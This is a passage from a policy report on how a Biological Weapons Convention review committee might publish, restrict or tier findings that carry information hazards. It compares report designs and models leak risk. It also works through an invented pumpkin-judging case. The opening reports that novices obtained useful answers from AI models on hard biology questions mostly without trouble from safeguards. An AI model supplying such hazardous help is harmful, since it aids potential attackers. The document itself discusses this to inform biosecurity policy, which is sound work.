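Attackers may also be able to get most of the steps from AI without any report. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues got useful answers to hard questions, mostly without trouble from safeguards. If a determined reader can get a method from a model anyway, leaving it out of a report protects less than it used to, and that reader may mainly learn from the report what to ask about. Zhang and colleagues recognised an attention hazard in their own paper, since readers learn from it that AI can make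 up for missing expertise. They left out operational detail and published the paper so that governments could prepare.

Technical detail still matters, because the biologists using Mythos Preview still made an average of more than four errors that would each have ruined the work. A passage checked by experts could correct one of these errors, and the reader would have good reason to trust it over the model. The most hazardous details may therefore be those that current models get wrong, and a committee can't identify them by checking whether the information is already online.

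The models' other weakness has been judgement. In April the graders found that Mythos Preview did not reliably distinguish promising ideas from hopeless ones. A good threat assessment does make that distinction, so a ranked list of credible dangers could give an attacker with AI something the model lacks, even if each entry is only a line long. This advantage may not last, because by September Anthropic's staff scientists were reporting that Mythos 5.1 challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, although they still needed their own expertise to get useful answers.

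For most novices, laboratory work still seems to be a larger obstacle than lack of information. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, almost 95 per cent of the people who had eight weeks of AI help failed to complete the core tasks, even though they did not have to buy equipment or avoid the police. A general report would probably do little to improve a novice's chances. There is much less evidence about small groups with some training, whose members could pool their skills and make better use of both the report and the AI model.

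Researchers could study the effect of a report without using biology, by asking volunteers to work out a security flaw that manufacturers fixed long ago. Some volunteers would get a general warning about the flaw, others a ranked list of possible flaws, and others nothing. Half of each group would also have an AI model whose training data does not mention the flaw. Comparing how many people in each group worked out the flaw, with and without AI, would show how much a general warning helps and how much AI adds to that. The experiment would not measure how many of them could succeed in a laboratory.

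## Closed, public and tiered reports compared

Delegates in Geneva will probably have to choose a form of reporting before anyone runs that experiment. They can draw on a survey of what governments want from scientific advice, a one-day pilot of methods for rating dangers, and a written procedure for deciding what to publish.

### What governments asked for

*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) describes an anonymous survey that UNIDIR sent to all 183 states then in the BWC. Of the 42 that replied, 39 said that a mechanism for reviewing science was important or essential. Revill and colleagues warn that the replies are not statistically representative, and the 141 states that did not answer may well be less keen. Among the reasons doubters gave were that the treaty has no verification and no institution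 to carry out Article X.

Respondents wanted more than one kind of document. Of those who answered each question, 37 of 38 rated recommendations important or essential, and 37 of 40 said the same of short briefing papers, as did 32 of 38 of in-depth technical reports. Nearly all wanted the documents to serve technical experts in their own countries, and most also wanted them to serve diplomats in Geneva. Fourteen governments also considered industry and academic researchers essential readers, and a report restricted to governments would not reach those readers.

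Revill and colleagues suggest writing technical reports for experts and separate recommendations for policymakers. Their aim is clarity, but a committee could also publish the plainer document and restrict the technical one. Forman and colleagues later made a similar proposal for practical reasons, in which the Review Group would send States Parties a short procedural report and give the Reporting Committee a detailed one with citations. This would spare diplomats a long document but do little to keep the details secret, because the Review Group's experts, up to one from each state, would have helped write the detailed report.

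In its survey, UNIDIR asked states which documents they wanted, but not whether the documents should be public. The options it listed for keeping experts independent included declarations of competing interests, but not a promise of secrecy. One government wanted meetings open to all relevant experts, except for issues better discussed in a closed session. Governments that asked for technical reports may have assumed that the reports would be public, or that only governments would read them.

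### The 2019 pilot

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, ran an exercise with the US National Academies on 1 August 2019, during a BWC meeting of experts in Geneva. Thirty people from 17 countries and three international organisations tried out two ways of rating new science. The partnership's *Assessing the Potential Biosecurity Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science* (2019) gives the results.

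One method was the set of four factors from the National Academies' 2018 report on synthetic biology. The other came from Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons. Users of Tucker's method judge how easily someone could misuse a technology and how well governments could control it, then compare the costs and benefits of possible policies. Participants worked in groups of 12 to 15 on two invented cases. In one, vaccine research on an animal virus had accidentally produced a strain that could infect people. In the other, scientists had engineered a gut microbe to treat an infection common in hospitals.

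The groups worried more about the virus with either method. Tucker's method was quicker for a first screening, while the National Academies' covered the technical questions in more depth. The agreement is only weak evidence that the methods are reliable, because two methods that ranked two cases at random would agree half the time, and most people would consider a new human virus more worrying than a medicine without using any method.

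More usefully, the structured discussion exposed hidden assumptions. Some participants had been imagining a large, well-equipped laboratory and others a small group with few resources, and they discovered this quickly enough to resolve it. A BWC committee would need to do the same, because people who disagree about whether a sentence is dangerous are often thinking of different attackers.

The participants did not practise deciding what to publish. The virus case would have suited a discussion of disclosure, because some of the experimental information was already circulating among scientists when the unwelcome result appeared. But the groups only rated the danger, and the organisers concentrated on the part of Tucker's method that assesses a technology, to make the two methods comparable.

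Participants also could not agree on how to rate benefits. Some wanted to reuse the factors for risk, since a technique that is easy to use is also easier to use for good. Others preferred to consider benefits in each area, such as public health and farming. Without some way to rate benefits, a committee that finds a passage dangerous cannot decide whether to publish it anyway.

### The Meselson Center's procedure

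*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a procedure that ends in a decision about publication. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues designed it for research at RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, and hope that other institutions will adapt it.

Researchers fill in the first form while they are still writing a proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. They first consider whether the project could uncover a new kind of information hazard, produce a new example of a known kind or make an existing one worse. If the answer is no and the managers agree, the form ends there. Otherwise the researchers describe the information, who might misuse it and how much harm that could do, what would reduce the risk and how they plan to publish. They also list the benefits that would be lost if the information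 stayed secret. Managers then decide whether the project goes ahead.

The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers complete it within eight weeks of starting the project, when they know more about what they are likely to find. They estimate likelihoods on a scale from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (near certainty). They also consider whether anyone could prevent misuse, notice it early or trace it to a culprit, and "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Before publication, they go through both forms again in case they have found something nobody foresaw.

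Assessors then average the scores for likelihood and for consequences, convert each average to an "anchored score", and look up the pair in a five-by-five grid. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 give an intermediate risk.

| Risk group | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
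| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Managers use the grid as a guide and also read the written answers before deciding. In difficult cases they can consult an advisory review board that includes outside experts. Atanda and colleagues recommend keeping a log of decisions and the reasons for them, and suggest publishing anonymised summaries or overall statistics.

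They acknowledge the grid's main weakness, which is that it can put probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent in the same box. For an event that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher one. They advise extra care, and perhaps a direct calculation, for events that are both very unlikely and very severe. Many of the dangers that worry BWC delegates are of this kind, so the committee would probably learn more from the questions than from the scores. Averages can also hide a single alarming answer, since scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average only 2.

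The team refined its questions in a tabletop exercise and tried the procedure on RAND projects, but it does not report whether two groups of reviewers would reach the same decision about the same project. The procedure also relies on managers who can stop a project or hold back a paper, and the BWC's experts will have no managers. Governments would be the main recipients in Geneva, and one expert the team consulted warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if it was shared on a need-to-know basis.

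### How long could a restricted report stay secret?

The earlier leak example assumed that each person who saw a sensitive passage had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, which is an invented figure. If that is the risk over one year, the chance that none of the 25 members of the Reporting Committee leaks the passage is about 0.78, and the chance that none of the 189 governments does is about 0.15. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 189 States Parties in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* and NTI count 190, but one more government hardly changes the result.

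A warning often has to stay secret for longer than a year, because defenders need time to act on it. Over the four years allowed for building a defence in the earlier worked example, the chance of keeping the secret falls to about two in three for ten recipients, 37% for the committee, and about one in 2,000 for all the governments.

| Recipients | Secret for one year | Secret for four years |
|---|---|---|
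| 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 189 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |

Governments would match the committee's overall risk of a leak only if each were between seven and eight times less likely to leak than a committee member. That is a lot to expect, because each government would pass the report to several advisers and perhaps to a translator.

Leaks are also unlikely to be independent, because some reports are much more tempting to leak than others. Suppose that half of all restricted reports are too dull for anyone to leak, and that each government has a 2 per cent chance of leaking any of the rest. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but about half of all reports now stay secret for a year, instead of 15 per cent. Almost all of these are the dull ones, and about 98 per cent of the interesting reports still leak.

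A closed report shared with all States Parties would reach any member with a hidden weapons programme, even if nobody leaked it. Closing the report can still keep it from terrorists and lone individuals for a while.

### Four designs

A fully public report has no restricted text to leak, apart from its drafts. Every government gets the same report on the same day, and a delegate who finds it difficult can ask a university or an AI model for help. Outsiders can also point out mistakes, which gives other readers a reason to trust it. But the committee has to leave out everything it would not tell the whole world, including details that some defenders need. It may also spend a long time agreeing on safe wording.

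Restricting the report to States Parties is probably the worst of the four designs, even though it looks fair because all governments get the same text. The report would have too many recipients to stay secret for long. A delegate from a country with few specialists could not freely show it to the scientists who might explain it, and companies that make vaccines or diagnostic tests would not see it at all. If the committee had made a mistake, very few people could notice it.

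A public report with a restricted annex keeps most of the benefits of openness, but someone has to decide who receives the annex. If every state does, the annex is about as likely to leak as a closed report. If only some do, the others have a legitimate grievance, and the committee faces the problem that defeated selective sharing of the H5N1 papers in 2012. Everyone will also know that the committee is withholding information. Cautious members may move more and more material into the annex, because that settles arguments more easily than finding better wording.

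An annex would also cost money. In 2021 Revill and colleagues estimated that translating a 40-page report into the other five UN languages would cost 44,200 dollars, and another full-time professional in the Implementation Support Unit 188,580 dollars a year. Hiring someone at that cost to look after restricted documents would use about 9 per cent of the treaty's present annual budget.

The remaining design combines a public report with separate briefings for people who can build a defence, such as the makers of a diagnostic test or of screening software. There may be ten or fewer of them, and the committee can brief them within weeks, without waiting for the annual report. The Microsoft team did much the same when it told DNA companies about a weakness before publishing it. But the approach works only if there is a defence to build and the committee knows who could build it. Governments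 may also dislike their experts talking privately with companies. The committee could reassure them by naming the recipients once the defence is in place.

| | Fully public | Closed to all States Parties | Public with a restricted annex | Public with separate briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak risk | Drafts only | High | High if all states get the annex, lower if few do | Fairly low while recipients are few |
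| Equal treatment | Same text for everyone | Same text for governments, nothing for others | Equal only if all states get the annex | Same report for all governments, extra detail for those who can use it |
| Use to states without expertise | Good if the writing is clear | Poor, because delegates can't freely ask for help | Good for the public part | Good, especially if they can obtain the defence |
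| Trust | High, because anyone can check the reasoning | Low outside governments | Mixed, because readers wonder what is in the annex | Fairly high if the committee later names the recipients |
| Speed | Yearly, once members agree on the wording | Yearly, and slow to help industry | Slowest, with two texts and rules for handling one of them | Briefings within weeks, report yearly |

Most findings would need only the public report. Briefings are the best addition when a few identifiable people can fix the problem. An annex makes more sense when governments have to provide the defence and need to see the evidence, for example to decide whether to stockpile a medicine. If nobody can build a defence, a restricted version has little purpose, and the committee has to choose between publishing a carefully worded sentence and saying nothing.

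### A finding goes through review

In this invented example, growers in 189 villages compete every autumn for the heaviest pumpkin, and all have promised not to add water. Judges tap each pumpkin because a waterlogged one sounds dull. A committee of 25 gardeners publishes a yearly report on new ways of cheating.

One member, Ana, notices that two gardening articles, each harmless alone, together describe a cheat. Her draft says, "Growers can inject water-absorbing gel through the stem and seal the hole with wax, and the pumpkin will pass the tapping test."

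Ana is uneasy about the sentence and phones one of two hazard reviewers, whom the committee chose at the start of its term. Emailing the draft to all the other members would create 24 more copies that could go astray. Anyone else who had seen the sentence could have raised the alarm too. The reviewers work through a short list of questions, several of them adapted from the Meselson Center's forms:

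- Has anyone already put the two articles together in public?
- Who could cheat with this sentence, and perhaps an AI model, who could not cheat without it?
- How much harm would they do, and could the villages undo it?
- Who needs the information to stop the cheating, and how much of it do they need?
- Would a report that left it out mislead the judges?

Nobody seems to have made the connection yet. Gel and wax are cheap, so many growers could use the trick at once, but the worst result is that the wrong pumpkin wins a prize. The reviewers give it 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, which suggests publishing the finding without the method. The judges need to know that tapping has become unreliable and what to do about it. A company that makes moisture meters needs to know about the gel, because its meters don't detect it.

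The reviewers suggest this wording: "Tapping no longer reliably detects added water. Judges should also measure each pumpkin and compare its weight with the usual weight for its size." This advice works however the water got in, so it reveals little about the method. In the earlier stale bread example, by contrast, the most useful advice pointed to the oven. Reviewers should look for a defence that works against many methods, although they won't always find one.

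They then show the new wording to two gardeners who have not seen the draft, and give them an hour and an AI model to work out the trick. One guesses that something inside the pumpkin holds the water still, but neither identifies the gel and wax. This is a good test for pumpkins, but it would be a bad idea for a serious biological danger because the testers might succeed.

The reviewers only make recommendations. The committee discusses the wording in a closed session and accepts it by 21 votes to four. The four wanted to name the gel, because judges can't check a claim without knowing the cause. The report adds: "Four members would have described the method so that judges could verify the problem." Their full reasons go into a confidential log, with a date for reviewing the decision.

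The report does not say which villages the four come from. Forman and colleagues recommend the same for the BWC, because states might otherwise accept or reject a scientific opinion based on the nationality of whoever holds it. They also suggest stating how confident the experts are, so that the committee can express doubt without voting.

Meanwhile, the committee's chair tells the meter company about the gel, and the company promises to keep it secret. By the next autumn the company has a working meter, and the committee publishes a full account, including the company's name.

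A BWC committee would find this harder. Its members would be less sure of their scores, the defence might take years, and the draft BWC rules do not provide for a reviewer, a log or a vote. But the committee could adopt most of these steps at little cost and without new technology, and members would know whom to call between meetings instead of waiting for the next one.

### Would hazard review become censorship?

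A government could abuse such a review by having its expert call an embarrassing passage an information hazard. The experts would officially be independent, but governments would nominate them. Revill and colleagues cite a study of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board which found that some members had very close relationships with their national delegations. In a body that works by consensus, one such expert could block a sentence indefinitely without giving a political reason.

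The committee could make hazard reviews harder to abuse by limiting what they may change. Reviewers could remove details that would help someone cause harm, but not a conclusion, a criticism or a statement of how worried the experts are. Anyone who objected to a passage would have to explain in writing who could misuse it and how. An expert with a political complaint would therefore have to invent a technical objection that 24 other specialists would read.

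The committee could also require a majority vote to withhold a passage. In the earlier example, each of the 25 members had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, and almost every useful sentence was blocked because any one member could veto it. If 13 members have to object, and they judge independently, the committee will wrongly block only about one useful sentence in 30,000. Political pressure would raise that rate, because members would no longer judge independently. If eight of them objected on their governments' orders, a harmless passage would be blocked when at least five of the other 17 objected by mistake, which would happen to about 12 per cent of such passages.

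States may resist voting, since the draft says that the experts should work by consensus. In UNIDIR's survey, 16 of 40 respondents supported voting procedures, and 24 supported including minority views in the report. Under majority rule, the one expert who understands why a sentence is hazardous may lose the vote. The committee could allow any three members to delay a passage for a fixed period, such as 60 days, while it consulted an outside specialist. It would then have to vote, so that no one could block the passage permanently.

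When a group drafts by consensus, any member can already get a sentence removed by refusing to agree to it, and need not give an honest reason, so hazard review would not introduce censorship. A written objection at least leaves a record. The committee could also publish how many passages it had reviewed, changed and withheld, so that a sudden increase would prompt questions. Neither measure would reveal what experts had left out of their first drafts to avoid trouble in their own countries.

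### Would tiers breach Article X?

An annex sent only to selected states would be hard to reconcile with the promise of scientific exchange in Article X. This objection applies much less to separate briefings, because every government would get the same report and the extra detail would go to people who could act on it.

But the people who can build defences are probably concentrated in richer countries, and their governments might hear about the briefings informally. The inequality would then remain but be harder to see. The committee could reduce it by publishing its criteria for choosing recipients and letting every state nominate a laboratory. It could also explain refusals and allow appeals, as the IBBIS scheme does for researchers.

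Equal treatment also involves more than sending everyone the same text. According to a United Nations (2025) background document, Article X means that states should carry out their other duties in ways that promote peaceful biology and avoid hampering development. On that reading, a state that lacks a diagnostic test has a stronger claim to the finished test than to an account of how someone might defeat the old one. The committee could therefore ask the people it briefs to promise in advance that all States Parties can obtain the resulting defence on fair terms.

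Whether states accept tiers might also depend on such a promise. In UNIDIR's survey, 16 of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states thought a science body should deal with international cooperation, compared with seven of 16 from the Western Group. If the briefings led mainly to products that only rich countries could afford, many governments would see the secrecy as another export control, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block it.
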